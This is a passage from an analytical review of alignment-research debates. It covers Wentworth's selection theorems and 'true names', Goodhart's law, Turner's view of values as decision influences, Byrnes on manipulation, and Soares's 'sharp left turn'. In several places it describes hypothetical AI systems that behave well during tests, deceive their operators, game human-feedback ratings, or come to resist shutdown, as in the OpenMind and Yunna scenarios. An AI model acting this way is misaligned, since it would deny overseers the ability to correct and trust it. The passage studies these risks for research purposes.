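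In one history, an outsider offers 6 Google shares for 2 Apple shares. Only Ann has Apple shares, and she accepts. Another outsider then offers 4 Apple shares for 4 Google shares. Ben would lose from this trade, but Ann gains, so she accepts. She now has 8 Apple and 2 Google shares, and Ben still has 6 Google shares.

In the other history, Ben receives the mirror-image offers. He gives 2 Google shares for 6 Apple shares, then 4 Apple shares for 4 Google shares. He ends with 8 Google shares and 2 Apple shares, while Ann still has her 6 Apple shares. In both histories, the market holds 8 shares of each company.

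| Who traded | Ann holds | Ben holds | Gives 1 Google for 1 Apple? | Gives 1 Apple for 1 Google? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 Apple, 2 Google | 6 Google | Yes | No |
| Ben | 6 Apple | 2 Apple, 8 Google | No | Yes |

No utility function over the market's total holdings can produce both rows. The first row requires 9 Apple and 7 Google to rank above 8 of each, and 7 Apple and 9 Google to rank no higher than 8 of each. The second row requires the opposite. Yet no series of swaps can leave the market with fewer shares of one company and no more of the other, because that would leave Ann or Ben worse off, and each of them refuses any swap that would make them worse off.

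The theorems fail here because they assume that preferences don't depend on how the system reached its present state. Wentworth proposed replacing the single utility function with a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto. A committee in which one member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms will keep whichever pizza it already has, and it has no preference cycle for anyone to exploit. He showed that such a committee can represent any set of preferences that contains no cycles, and speculated that human minds work somewhat like this. He hadn't worked out the case with uncertainty, which real agents always face.

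Soares challenged the argument in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), saying that competent traders wouldn't pass up certain gains and so have a reason to get rid of path dependence. Suppose Ann and Ben still have their original shares, and one outsider offers 3 Apple shares for 2 Google shares while another offers 3 Google shares for 2 Apple shares. Ben rejects the first offer because he would give up 4 in value for 3, and Ann rejects the second for the same reason. Accepting both would have left the market with 7 shares of each company, enough to make them both better off. Traders who saw this coming would sign a contract to accept both offers and share the gain.

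Wentworth largely came to accept this view. With David Lorell, he argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make contracts that complete them, which brings back the single utility function. One reader replied that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only a short-sighted veto rule, under which the agent refuses any swap that even one subagent dislikes. With a different rule, an agent might avoid the waste and still have incomplete preferences.

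The market remains a good counterexample to the claim that a system nobody can exploit must have a utility function. It doesn't settle whether selection for competence eventually produces one anyway. The example gives mixed support to Wentworth's method. Studying a real system exposed a hidden assumption in well-known theorems, but the correction to his own conclusion came from asking what ideal traders would do.

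### Later work on selection

Few researchers took up the programme at first. Reviewing Wentworth's proposal about two years later, Thomas Kwa said he hadn't seen much research on selection theorems and wondered if they were too hard for the field at that stage. Another reviewer, who writes as DragonGod, thought they were the most promising kind of agent foundations research but doubted that "agent" was the right category. A language model trained only to predict text doesn't fit the usual picture of an agent, so theorems about agents might not apply to it.

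Aran Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves several results of the kind Wentworth had asked for and cites his 2021 proposal. The simplest result concerns an agent that can see the full state of its environment. The agent has to bet in advance on whether a particular outcome will occur at most k times or more than k times in n attempts at some action, and then carry out the attempts. Its regret is the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible chance.

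Low regret limits how often the agent can make the wrong bet. If the right bet wins 75 percent of the time and the wrong one 25 percent, an agent that makes the wrong bet with probability w has a regret of w × (0.75 − 0.25)/0.75, or two thirds of w. An agent with a regret of 2 percent therefore makes the wrong bet 3 percent of the time.

An observer can use the bets to work out what the agent has learned. Suppose an action produces the outcome 30 percent of the time and the agent makes 100 attempts. A perfect bettor will choose "more than k" for every k from 0 to 29, and "at most k" from 30 upward. The observer counts 30 bets on "more", subtracts a half, divides by 100 and gets 0.295. For an imperfect bettor with average regret δ, one version of Nayebi's bound puts the average error of such estimates at no more than

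1.73/√n + 1.5δ,

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 10,000 attempts and 2 percent regret, this comes to about 5 percentage points. An agent that does well on these bets must therefore have something equivalent to a model of how its actions change the world. Nayebi also proved that agents with only a partial view of their environment need a memory that works somewhat like beliefs.

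The result is stronger than the older observation that a good agent could use a world model, because it shows that the agent in this setting must use one. But it applies only to what the bets test, and no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must track distinctions its tasks never require. The agent can also do well without an accurate model if it has a single attempt per bet. The result doesn't establish what the agent wants, which is what Wentworth most hoped to learn about humans.

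### Letting each system help align the next

A critic can accept that present methods won't work at every scale but deny that they need to. If the next system can help people align the one after it, a method only has to be good enough for that next system. One commenter on *Robustness to Scale* said his scheme probably required only that one more training update not make a model much better. Another pointed out that a model that learns both sides of an unequal game, such as proposing plans and checking them, might improve faster on one side. The first commenter agreed that those were the interesting cases, and that such a weak assumption is rarely enough.

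Max Harms developed a fuller version of the reply in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagined an AI called Yunna, roughly equal to a thousand fast and very clever people working together. Her developers have imperfectly trained her to be "corrigible", meaning that she accepts correction and shutdown. She thinks in readable English, and a large staff inspects her internals and sets traps for her. Harms asked whether a careful team could work step by step from Yunna to a fully corrigible AI. He put the chance of disaster at 25 percent from a sudden jump in ability, 50 percent from deception and 70 percent from confusion about what corrigibility is. If these risks are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. He called the attempt reckless, but saw no proof that it had to fail.

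Wentworth had set out his main answer three years earlier, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He argued that humanity probably survives if people can align AI by trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, so research to reduce the risk should concentrate on cases where this loop breaks. A sudden leap in capability would break it, and so would an AI that deliberately behaves well during tests, but he spent most of the essay on more ordinary failures that require neither.

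One concern is that training can hide problems instead of fixing them. Wentworth described a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs and make the rest fail silently. He said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, has the same flaw because it favours mistakes that raters consistently miss. Real organizations hide problems all the time, and he said this hasn't killed everyone because twentieth-century technology had limited power.

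People may also not know what to ask. Someone who gets an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage may never ask whether it would make a good bomb, and testing the generator won't prompt them to. A more capable adviser doesn't necessarily help. Wentworth imagined a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One AI warns him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets the enemy see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them, even if they debate. He could mix the powder himself, but he would be following instructions he doesn't understand from an AI he has no reason to trust. This is the strongest part of the answer to Harms, because each generation of overseers would have the same trouble judging the system that is supposed to help them.

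Finally, people can't always measure what they want. In an example Wentworth borrowed from Paul Christiano, trial and error can teach you how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him work out whether he should.

Harms and Wentworth argued the point further in the comments on *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*. Harms expected an AI like Yunna to search her own mind for signs of scheming. Wentworth replied that training could only reward her for sounding as if she had searched, which might be easier than doing it. Harms compared her to an algebra student, for whom each passed test is some evidence of understanding even if no test is conclusive. Wentworth thought this reasoning usually fails in practice because people misunderstand how what they can observe relates to what they care about. In his view, fields that make progress despite such problems mostly have some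 external check, such as customers who can tell when a product is bad.

Wentworth has a good case that passing tests can mislead people, but his conclusion about priorities needs more support. Even where trial and error would work, someone has to do it well, so effort there isn't wasted. Feedback also comes in degrees, and researchers can sometimes restate a hard problem in a form they can test. The failure of testing also doesn't show that theory would succeed. The lord needs chemistry, and chemists learned much of it by mixing things. Wentworth accepts experiments of that sort, as his example of beams and columns shows, but they help only if researchers can tell when they have found the right concept. His 2022 essay proposed judging this by whether a definition still holds when a powerful system optimizes for it.

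## The 2022 argument that alignment needs definitions that survive optimization

Wentworth had explained this standard earlier in 2022 in *Why Agent Foundations*, his essay for newcomers. He starts with what he calls the obvious stupid idea, which is to have people label plans, actions or outcomes as good or bad, then train an AI to pursue the good ones and avoid the bad. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one version. He assumes that developers could do this efficiently at scale, and asks why it still wouldn't produce an aligned AI.

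### From human labels to Goodhart's law

One problem is that training favors whatever looks good to the raters, including their mistakes, a flaw he later pointed out in human feedback. The other is the danger of mesa-optimizers. Even if every label were right, the AI might learn a goal that merely coincided with the good labels during training.

Both failures look fine at first, since the AI behaves roughly well in situations like those it was trained on. Wentworth thinks they become serious only under optimization pressure, because of Goodhart's law. He illustrates the law with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded it for the number of nails it made, and within a few years it was making huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, it made nails more like lumps of steel.

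Most things that look good to people in daily life are good, but this link can fail when something optimizes for appearance. Cooks who optimize for photographs produce burgers that are awkward to eat and taste mediocre. A powerful AI that optimized for appearances might produce a world that only looks good, perhaps with nobody alive in it. An AI trained on perfect labels could do as much damage by pursuing a slightly wrong goal just as hard.

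Researchers outside this circle also worry about stand-in goals. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), a paper from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, says that an AI optimizing a learned approximation of the true reward might overlook side effects or seek power. Wentworth's distinctive claim is that people can sometimes escape Goodhart's law altogether.

### Zero correlation and zero information

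His example is a secure electronic device that leaks a radio signal. The engineers design it so that the leak has zero correlation with the signals inside, which they use as a stand-in for leaking no information. An adversary later recovers information about those signals anyway, using fourth-order statistics, which involve averages of products of four values.

A smaller case shows how this can happen. Suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the device leaks Y = X². Correlation is a rescaled form of covariance, which here is

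E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] = E[X³] − 0 × 2/3 = 0.

An engineer who checked only correlation would approve this device, but an eavesdropper who receives Y can tell whether X is 0, because Y is 0 when X is 0 and 1 otherwise.

Mutual information measures how much, on average, seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Before listening, the eavesdropper faces three equally likely values, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty. Afterwards, one time in three, no uncertainty remains. The other two times, X could be −1 or 1, which leaves 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 2/3 of a bit, and the mutual information is

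I(X; Y) = 1.585 − 0.667 ≈ 0.92 bits.

The "uncorrelated" leak gives away more than half of what there was to learn.

Wentworth's engineers should have required zero mutual information, which holds only if the two signals are independent. By a standard theorem of information theory, no calculation on Y can increase its information about X. If Y contains no information about X, even an adversary with unlimited computing power can't learn anything about X from it.

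He calls such a definition a "true name", a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended under a lot of optimization pressure. He thinks this example shows that the common claim that everything is an imperfect proxy is basically wrong. When a reader asked for more examples, he listed temperature, force, mass, electric charge, probability and causality. Each was once a vague intuition, and people eventually found a robust mathematical formulation for it, and often instruments to measure it.

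A true name should be recognizable partly because it turns up in many different instances of the same concept. For Wentworth, the real test is to show, mathematically and by experiment, that anything satisfying the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

Garrabrant mostly agreed with the essay but objected to its definition of a true name. Wentworth had called true names "precise", but Garrabrant thought they tended to be general, which is almost the opposite. He said robustness to optimization was closer, but that it follows from having a true name and doesn't define one. Similarly, nobody would define inertia as resistance to people who try to push things. Wentworth replaced "precise" with "robust" and agreed that he hadn't found the true name of true names. The radio example still holds, but the programme's central concept remains partly intuitive. Researchers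 can use the concept more easily to test a candidate definition than to find one.

### Approximations that hold everywhere

One reader objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information, because that would take an infinite sample. If two fair coins each land heads, heads, tails in three flips, the mutual information calculated from those flips is again about 0.92 bits, even though the coins are independent. The reader also thought that no real device would reach exactly zero, since physical parts always influence one another a little.

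Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. A stand-in can be inexact and still be safe to optimize, as long as it is never far off. Let u be the true utility and v the stand-in, and suppose that they differ by at most ε for every option. Let a be the option with the highest true utility and b the option that maximizes the stand-in. Then

u(b) ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ u(a) − 2ε.

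The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because b scores at least as well as a on the stand-in. Maximizing v therefore loses at most 2ε of true utility, no matter how hard the search is.

The error has to be small on every plan, not just on average. Optimizing a stand-in that is within half a point of the true value on every plan loses at most one point. But suppose there are a million plans with true values from 0 to 10, and a stand-in is exactly right about all of them except one worthless plan, which it rates at 11. Its average error is about a hundred-thousandth of a point, and an inspector who checked a thousand plans at random would have a one in a thousand chance of finding the mistake. An optimizer that searches all the plans will pick the worthless one every time and lose all 10 points.

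The reader answered that a finite sample can't guarantee even an approximate value for mutual information. Wentworth said that engineers don't need to measure the leakage of arbitrary devices, because they can design one whose leakage they know to be small. Programmers similarly write code that they can tell will finish, although no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will. The reader thought this worked only for systems whose rules people can read, whereas the laws of physics have to be inferred from observations.

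Wentworth is right that engineers can do better than sampling, because they know a lot about how their hardware works. Another participant pointed out that a thick enough lead wall will bring the leak within an acceptable tolerance. That tolerance has to be chosen carefully, because small leaks can add up. If each message reveals a thousandth of a bit about the same 128-bit key, 128,000 messages might be enough to give it away. For human values, the harder problem is showing that a stand-in is close to them everywhere a powerful AI might search. The 2ε bound specifies what a safe approximation would have to achieve, but not how to find one.

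### Leaks that nobody modeled

Another reader called the radio example flat out wrong, because two signals can each reveal nothing about a secret and still reveal it together. Suppose a device's power use and radio leak behave like two independent fair coin flips, and one bit of the key is 0 when the flips match and 1 when they differ.

| Power use A | Radio leak B | Key bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
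| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An adversary who sees only the radio leak learns nothing about the key bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever B is. The same is true of an adversary who sees only the power use. An adversary who sees both knows the key bit for certain, so the two signals together have one bit of mutual information with the key, although each alone has none.

The definition can handle this if engineers require zero mutual information between the secret and everything the adversary can observe, taken together. But they then need to know what the adversary can observe, and real devices leak in ways nobody planned. In *Side Channels Are Common*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) highlighted research showing that the microphones built into ordinary PCs pick up electromagnetic leakage from the machine's computations. The leakage often survives in recordings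 and internet calls, even after lossy compression, and an attacker can exploit it from a distance without running code on the computer.

A reader who mostly sympathized with Wentworth distinguished between failing to notice a channel and failing to see how an adversary could exploit a known one. A true name protects against the second failure. It can also help people look for channels they have missed, because a proof makes them write down their assumptions. The reader thought that if true names were supposed to make a plan safe under unlimited optimization, the strategy was "kind of sunk". Yet they saw no hope of a convincing safety argument without true names, because the considerations were too many and too messy. Wentworth agreed that proofs are valuable even though they depend on assumptions. Such a proof rules out many unknown dangers at once, and if its conclusion is false, people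 learn that one of their assumptions was wrong.

The example also differs from alignment because the eavesdropper is an enemy from the start, whereas alignment aims to build an AI that isn't one. Another defender of the essay said that an aligned AI would help keep the plan on course, so it wouldn't exploit every tiny flaw. The same defender admitted that Wentworth had given no argument that people could achieve alignment by guessing true names. The radio example shows that people have occasionally found a definition that holds up against a determined adversary, within the limits of what they modeled.

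### Luck, markets and degrees of difficulty

People often solve such problems without any mathematics. Wentworth acknowledges that factories now make good nails, despite the pressure to cut corners, mainly because of competitive markets and reputation. These worked long before economists had robust theories of either. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key only once, seemed obviously secure long before anyone could prove it.

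Wentworth argued that without true names, developers might get lucky with alignment too, but they might also get it wrong and not realize until too late. People have repeatedly botched markets and encryption, often with disastrous results, because it is hard to tell which parts of a working system are essential. He also thought there was plenty of evidence that nobody was likely to align AI by accident, but he left it for another essay.

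One reader rejected the choice between luck and true names, arguing that the difficulty of alignment depends on how early and how sharply an AI comes under pressure to resist correction as it grows more capable. If there is no such pressure, alignment happens by default. As the pressure rises, developers need better prosaic methods for catching bad behavior and keeping the AI correctable. They need true names only at the extreme, where the pressure is effectively unlimited.

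This picture is more useful than Wentworth's because it allows for oversight that is imperfect but good enough. It also shows that an opponent of agent foundations has to believe the real difficulty lies somewhere in the middle. Neither the reader nor Wentworth had a measurement that would settle the matter.

Another reader wondered why alignment should be special. Reinforcement learning researchers have no true names for "agents", "actions" or "rewards", yet they still improve their systems, for instance by making them learn better from biased data. Wentworth's essay contains a partial reply. Failures to learn well from biased data usually show up in tests, whereas the failures he worries about look like success until optimization pressure increases.

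### Values that need no grader

In November 2022, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, quoted the passage on true names but drew a different conclusion from the danger Wentworth described. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), Turner considered an AI that searches for the plan that a grader, such as a simulated person, scores highest. The search favors plans that deceive the grader. Turner was fairly sure that nobody would find a grading rule that could withstand this search, and he advised against building that kind of AI.

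His follow-up essay, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022), gives the example of a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. A clever enough child would then look for ways to fool her, so her judgment would have to be right about every plan the child could think of. Or she could make the child care about working hard, in which case the child would have no reason to look for ways to fool her.

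Turner thinks of values as influences on decisions rather than scores to maximize. Someone who loves candy may have thousands of small dispositions, such as reaching for candy when they see it or planning to get some when hungry. Remove one of these and the person still loves candy in the ordinary sense. Turner doubted that anything in his own brain was a true name of his values that someone could optimize as hard as possible.

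He applied this to an AI that wants to make diamonds. It could simulate a malign superintelligence, which might trick it into believing that the simulation would yield vast numbers of diamonds. But the AI can predict that this would lead to few real diamonds, so it works on better manufacturing methods instead. Turner sketched a planner that considers five changes to its current plan at a time and keeps an improvement when it finds one, without searching all possible plans. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he called robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

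A critic replied that Turner had only moved the conflict out of view, because the programmer and the AI may mean different things by "diamond". If the AI found an easy way to make something it counted as diamond, it would see a good plan where the programmer would see an exploit. Another critic said that any AI able to do useful work must select its plans very strongly for something. Considering only two or three plans is no protection in itself, because some process had to produce those plans.

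Turner had anticipated a related objection, which he gave to an imagined Nate Soares, that the problem comes back as the AI gets smarter because it will in effect consider more options. Turner answered that an AI that already cared about diamonds wouldn't want to get "smarter" in a way that led it to deceive itself.

Turner's argument weakens one part of Wentworth's case, because an AI whose values are roughly right won't necessarily search for the worst error in them. But Turner accepts that a superintelligence that cared about entirely the wrong things would be fatal, so developers still have to get the values roughly right. To train an AI to value diamonds, he suggested rewarding a pretrained model whenever it collects one. The AI could still fail in the second way Wentworth's essay describes, by learning to value something that merely accompanied diamonds in training. To check for that,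 developers would need a way to find out what a trained system values.

### From values to the parts of agency

Wentworth hoped true names would provide such a check. He wrote that with robust definitions of optimizers and goals, researchers could inspect a trained system directly for unintended goals. To address mistaken labels, he suggested finding the true name of human values, if there is one. Failing that, researchers might find a "pointer" from which a system could work out those values, much as a competitive market determines which nails are worth making. They might also use a substitute for human values, such as corrigibility or "do what I mean".

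He then says that, wherever people start, they soon end up looking for the true names of optimization, goals, world models, abstraction, counterfactuals and embeddedness. This step justifies agent foundations in particular, rather than another attempt to make values precise. It is also the weakest step in the essay, because he gives no argument for it. One reader called it "the big missing piece" and had expected a search for human values to lead to ethics instead.

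Wentworth answered with an analogy from physics. In 1665, someone who wanted the true name of force might notice that heavier things take more force to push, and that pushing harder makes them speed up faster. This suggests a relationship among force, mass and acceleration. People already had a good definition of mass, he said, but still needed one for acceleration. They could measure force by how far a spring stretches, but they would have no particular reason to trust that measure in new situations. Today people trust it largely because experiments keep confirming that force equals mass times acceleration. Such relationships also help people find definitions. Heat, for instance, is much easier to define once temperature is defined.

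He wrote a short dialogue to show that values lead to agency. A philosopher starts to ask a question about Alice and Bob, who both want an apple, and an alignment researcher keeps interrupting to ask how to write this as a computer program. Wanting might mean having a utility function. In the standard theory, the inputs to that function are variables in the person's model of the world. So the program needs a world model, and something has to connect the "apple" in the model with an actual apple. Otherwise Alice might want only a certain pattern in her own senses.

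A reader thought the researcher was being pedantic, since the program could represent the apple as an object with a single property, its owner, and give Alice a utility of 1 when she owns it. Wentworth has the better argument on this point. The reader's program would be enough for a puzzle about who should get the apple, but not for an AI that has to find apples in the world and get one to Alice, because the program already has the connection between the label and the fruit built in.

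The dialogue doesn't show that every concept in the chain needs a true name, though, because any description of an engineering problem mentions many things the engineer never has to define robustly. Another of the essay's defenders noted that formal mathematics isn't enough, since zero correlation was also a mathematical definition. Nail buyers got what they wanted from markets without a theory of what makes a nail valuable. A good pointer to human values might likewise depend on only some of the concepts in Wentworth's list.

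The physics analogy is also limited because Wentworth had no law connecting goals, world models and optimization comparable to the one connecting force, mass and acceleration. Experimenters could measure those three quantities separately and check that the relationship held. Nayebi's later result linking low regret to world models is roughly such a law, but it doesn't cover goals. Wentworth's step is most convincing when the task is to inspect a trained system for hidden goals, which, as he had argued in 2021, raises questions about agency from the outset.

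### Whether the names exist

Several readers doubted that human values have a true name. One thought that even a pointer to them would be messy, since people treat some of their intuitions as real values and others as mere biases, with no clear rule for telling them apart. Wentworth replied that most people before the mid-twentieth century would have expected markets to be hopelessly messy too. As an undergraduate, he had argued to his adviser that some of their goals in systems biology were unrealistic because living things were inherently messy, but he later decided he had been completely wrong. He thinks a subject often looks messy because people haven't found the right concepts for it.

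Another reader raised a difficulty much like the one *Embedded Agency* illustrates with a toddler. Even a complete account of someone's confused preferences wouldn't settle what an AI should do about them. If the AI instead aims for whatever the person will endorse in hindsight, it has an incentive to brainwash them.

Wentworth accepted that if many clever people with strong incentives looked for a true name and failed, their failure would be evidence that none existed. He thought such evidence was scarce because few people had the skill to look.

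Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designed like the human brain, offered some evidence of this kind in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). He wanted to give an AI a robust concept of manipulation, so that it could advise people without controlling what they want. Corrigibility, one of Wentworth's proposed substitutes for human values, depends on the same distinction, because an AI could prevent its shutdown either by disabling the shutdown button or by talking its supervisor out of wanting to press it.

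Byrnes argued that the everyday concept of manipulation rests on a mistaken picture of free will. People think of a free choice as having no cause outside the person, and of a manipulated choice as one that began with somebody else. But every desire has earlier causes in biology and circumstances. The better an AI understands those causes, the less sense it can make of the distinction between free and manipulated choices.

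Byrnes reviewed the alternatives he could find. Harms had suggested, as a stopgap, comparing what people want after the AI acts with what they would have wanted had it done nothing. Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what people want. Demski had proposed recognizing an agent by whether observers can predict its ends more easily than its means. This doesn't help, because someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips might pursue them with a brilliant and unpredictable plan, and would still count as an agent. Another option was to build an AI that doesn't care what people end up believing or wanting. Byrnes thought such an AI would make a poor teacher, since explaining a difficult idea well requires caring whether the listener understands it. He guessed that manipulation and related concepts have no true name, or at least none useful for alignment.

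One reader offered an indirect argument that they do. A general intelligence probably works by breaking problems into smaller ones and giving each to a part of itself. If those parts hijacked one another to get their own jobs done, the whole would achieve very little, so any working intelligence must have some natural way of preventing this. The reader admitted that the argument didn't show how it is prevented. Byrnes replied that human minds don't have such separate parts. For example, someone drying a sweater for a night out still remembers the evening's plans, and so won't use a heat setting that would ruin the sweater. The reader said that people lose sight of their larger goals all the time.

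Byrnes's review is only modest evidence against Wentworth, because it covers a handful of proposals and Byrnes judged them by whether they would help with brain-like AI, without commenting on language models. But the concept he was looking for is one of the most important on Wentworth's list. Another reader suggested letting people decide case by case what counts as manipulation, and expected decent results. Byrnes had considered training an AI on such judgments, and said it would amount to giving up on a true name. He worried that an AI could gradually shift the judgments.

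## The claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment, 2022 to 2026

Wentworth argued that a slightly wrong goal becomes dangerous under enough optimization pressure. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted how that pressure would arrive. He expects that at some point a team's AI will start to work well far outside the situations it was trained on. He expects it to master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone, while the good behavior its developers trained into it fails to carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn", and it rests on the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. If he is right, people can learn little about the safety of later systems from the behavior of present ones.

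### Why competence would spread and goals would not

Soares first argues that very different training tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done. He believes a simple logical structure lies behind those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic lie behind every fact about combining and dividing bags of apples. He calls this structure an "attractor well" because an AI that gets close enough will tend to fall further in. The AI can then handle subjects nobody trained it on, just as people reached the Moon although evolution never selected them for rocket engineering.

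The well doesn't determine an AI's goal, because an AI can think clearly while pursuing almost any goal. Soares sees no second well that would draw it toward the goal its developers intended.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that capabilities generalize further than alignment because reality "hits back" at a belief that produces wrong predictions, but not at a goal that fits every training case and differs from the intended goal elsewhere. Byrnes quotes the passage in his review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025).

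Suppose a robot learns to pack parcels in a warehouse where every fragile item comes in a red box. If it misjudges weights, it will drop things, and training will correct it. But a robot trying to protect red boxes acts the same there as one trying to protect fragile contents, so training gives it no reason to change. In another warehouse, where glassware comes in blue boxes, both robots will lift equally well, but the one trying to protect red boxes will break the glasses.

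Soares also expects greater competence to undo an AI's good habits. An AI can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, so one that reasons well will find that its trained willingness to accept shutdown gets in the way. He thinks the reasoning will override the habit, just as mastering arithmetic corrects a person's old mistakes in sums.

Soares's main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection optimized apes for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives. The apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, which served their fitness well in their environment, though they couldn't think about fitness itself. Humans can, but they still eat for pleasure, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Soares notes that clever people often want more accurate beliefs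 but don't want to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction.

The comparison is also meant to show that the change can be abrupt. Humans used machines to outdo every other animal in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, while natural selection had produced no comparable jump in all its time acting on animals. Humans did this without being able to redesign their own brains, so the turn Soares describes doesn't require an AI that rewrites itself.

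Natural selection produced a general intelligence that doesn't pursue what selection favored, which proves that such an outcome is possible. This single case is weaker evidence about what AI developers will produce, since they can foresee the problem and adjust the training, as Soares concedes. He mentions several other objections, including that human culture explains the jump in human capabilities, but declines to argue them in the essay.

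### What good behavior before the turn is worth

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in many games and simulations. The AI pursues objectives its operators describe in English. It lets certain characters remove it from a game, avoids strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and answers moral dilemmas correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy after all.

After the turn, the AI's training not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely still works, because avoiding that mistake is part of thinking well. But the AI no longer accepts shutdown as it was trained to, and it may start deceiving its operators. The operators' earlier tests couldn't have warned them, since the AI really did behave well in the situations it met.

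This claim adds a specific cause to Garrabrant's worry about robustness to scale, and it gives a direct argument for foundational work. If an AI's behavior before the sharp left turn is weak evidence about its behavior afterward, confidence has to come from understanding why the AI pursues its goals and whether it would keep pursuing them with new abilities and concepts.

Soares comes close to this conclusion. He writes that people will probably have to master general intelligence before they have worked with it for long, and he guesses that clever training tricks won't be enough without "understanding and mastery". But he doesn't say the understanding must come from mathematics, or from agent foundations in particular. He calls the search for provable guarantees silly and would count an AGI as safe if it had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

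He also says he wouldn't be persuaded by language models that answer moral questions as well as any others. Chimps follow human cues better than squirrels do, he argues, but this doesn't make a smarter chimp any more likely to give up its hunger for the sake of fitness. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could an AI that passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't specify those thresholds in advance. He admits that his view is inconvenient, because people who doubt it now will probably go on doubting it until it is too late.

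That admission also limits the evidence his own side can use. If good behavior in present systems is weak evidence that alignment will last, his side can't treat bad behavior in the same systems as strong evidence that it will fail. The case for the turn then depends on the abstract argument about the well and the comparison with evolution, and later critics attacked both.

### Soares's verdicts on other people's plans

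In a companion essay, *On how various plans miss the hard bits* (2022), Soares reviewed current research proposals and asked whether any would keep an AI aligned through the sharp left turn. He wrote most of it as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them. He counted at least nine approaches that he thought either assumed the problem away or tried to get around it.

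One plan would train a second system to report what the AI knows, including whether it is contemplating deception, so that developers could train the deception out. Soares objected that the AI's new abilities might not come from training, much as humanity's technical knowledge accumulated in culture rather than genes. Further training might then be unable to correct the AI quickly. The reporting system might also become unable to interpret the AI's concepts. He wrote that someone who scanned mammal brains throughout their evolution could learn to decode the visual cortex, then find the same tools nearly useless on a brain that had begun to think about topology. A reporting system that could still interpret the AI would itself need to be very capable, and someone would have to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn.

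He made a similar complaint about plans to train AI to be truthful. He argued that nobody knows how to build an AI that will reliably go on making as much diamond as possible after the turn, and that "truth" is harder to specify than "diamond". In the comments, one of the people behind the truthfulness work replied that it was never supposed to solve the hard part. The commenter said he didn't see that part clearly and feared that a premature attempt on it would miss the point. Supporters of agent foundations have to take this worry seriously too, because theorists who start from the wrong concepts can spend years on them.

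The essay also includes a real exchange about an experiment by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who were studying how an AI might extend its goals as its picture of the world changed. They gave an image classifier labeled faces on which the expression always matched a written word, so the labels could refer to either. They then supplied unlabeled images in which the two did not match. Their algorithm found that either feature could explain the labels, treated each as a possible learning target, and queried a person about ambiguous cases, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. Armstrong called this a much simplified first step toward an AI whose goals improve when its abilities do. He had come to think that the key insights would no longer come from high-level philosophy or mathematics.

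Soares thought developers should certainly use such a tool, but he didn't see how it would get an AGI to pursue a chosen concept in the first place. The experiment shows that a system can detect an ambiguity between two features that its designers planted, but it doesn't test a system that invents concepts its designers lack, which Soares expects at the sharp left turn.

He was more favorable to theoretical research. He thought the work of Kosoy and Garrabrant addressed real confusions about minds, and he expected that, if it succeeded, it would help people aim even a mind that had been through a sharp left turn. But he thought such research would take a century at the pace of the previous decade, and he wanted fifty people working on it instead of three to six. He wrote that Wentworth's natural abstractions would directly solve a large part of the problem if they worked, though he didn't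 believe the central hypothesis. He gave slightly better odds to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, if it succeeded far beyond its ambitions at the time. He had tried to solve the problem himself for a few years and failed.

The sharp left turn argument supports foundational research mainly by ruling out the alternatives. Soares's essay offers little evidence that the research will succeed, and two years later MIRI closed its own agent foundations team, partly because the work was too slow.

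The argument depends most on the claim that an AI can become more capable without becoming more aligned. In Soares's summary, which may be imperfect, Vivek Hebbar objected that every correction during training teaches the AI something about both how to succeed and what to want. If people could judge outcomes accurately, they could therefore keep training until the AI was both capable and aligned. Soares replied that many of the AI's gains would come from elsewhere, just as people now get much of their ability from textbooks, and that those gains would not make it more aligned.

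### Pope on what was special about humans

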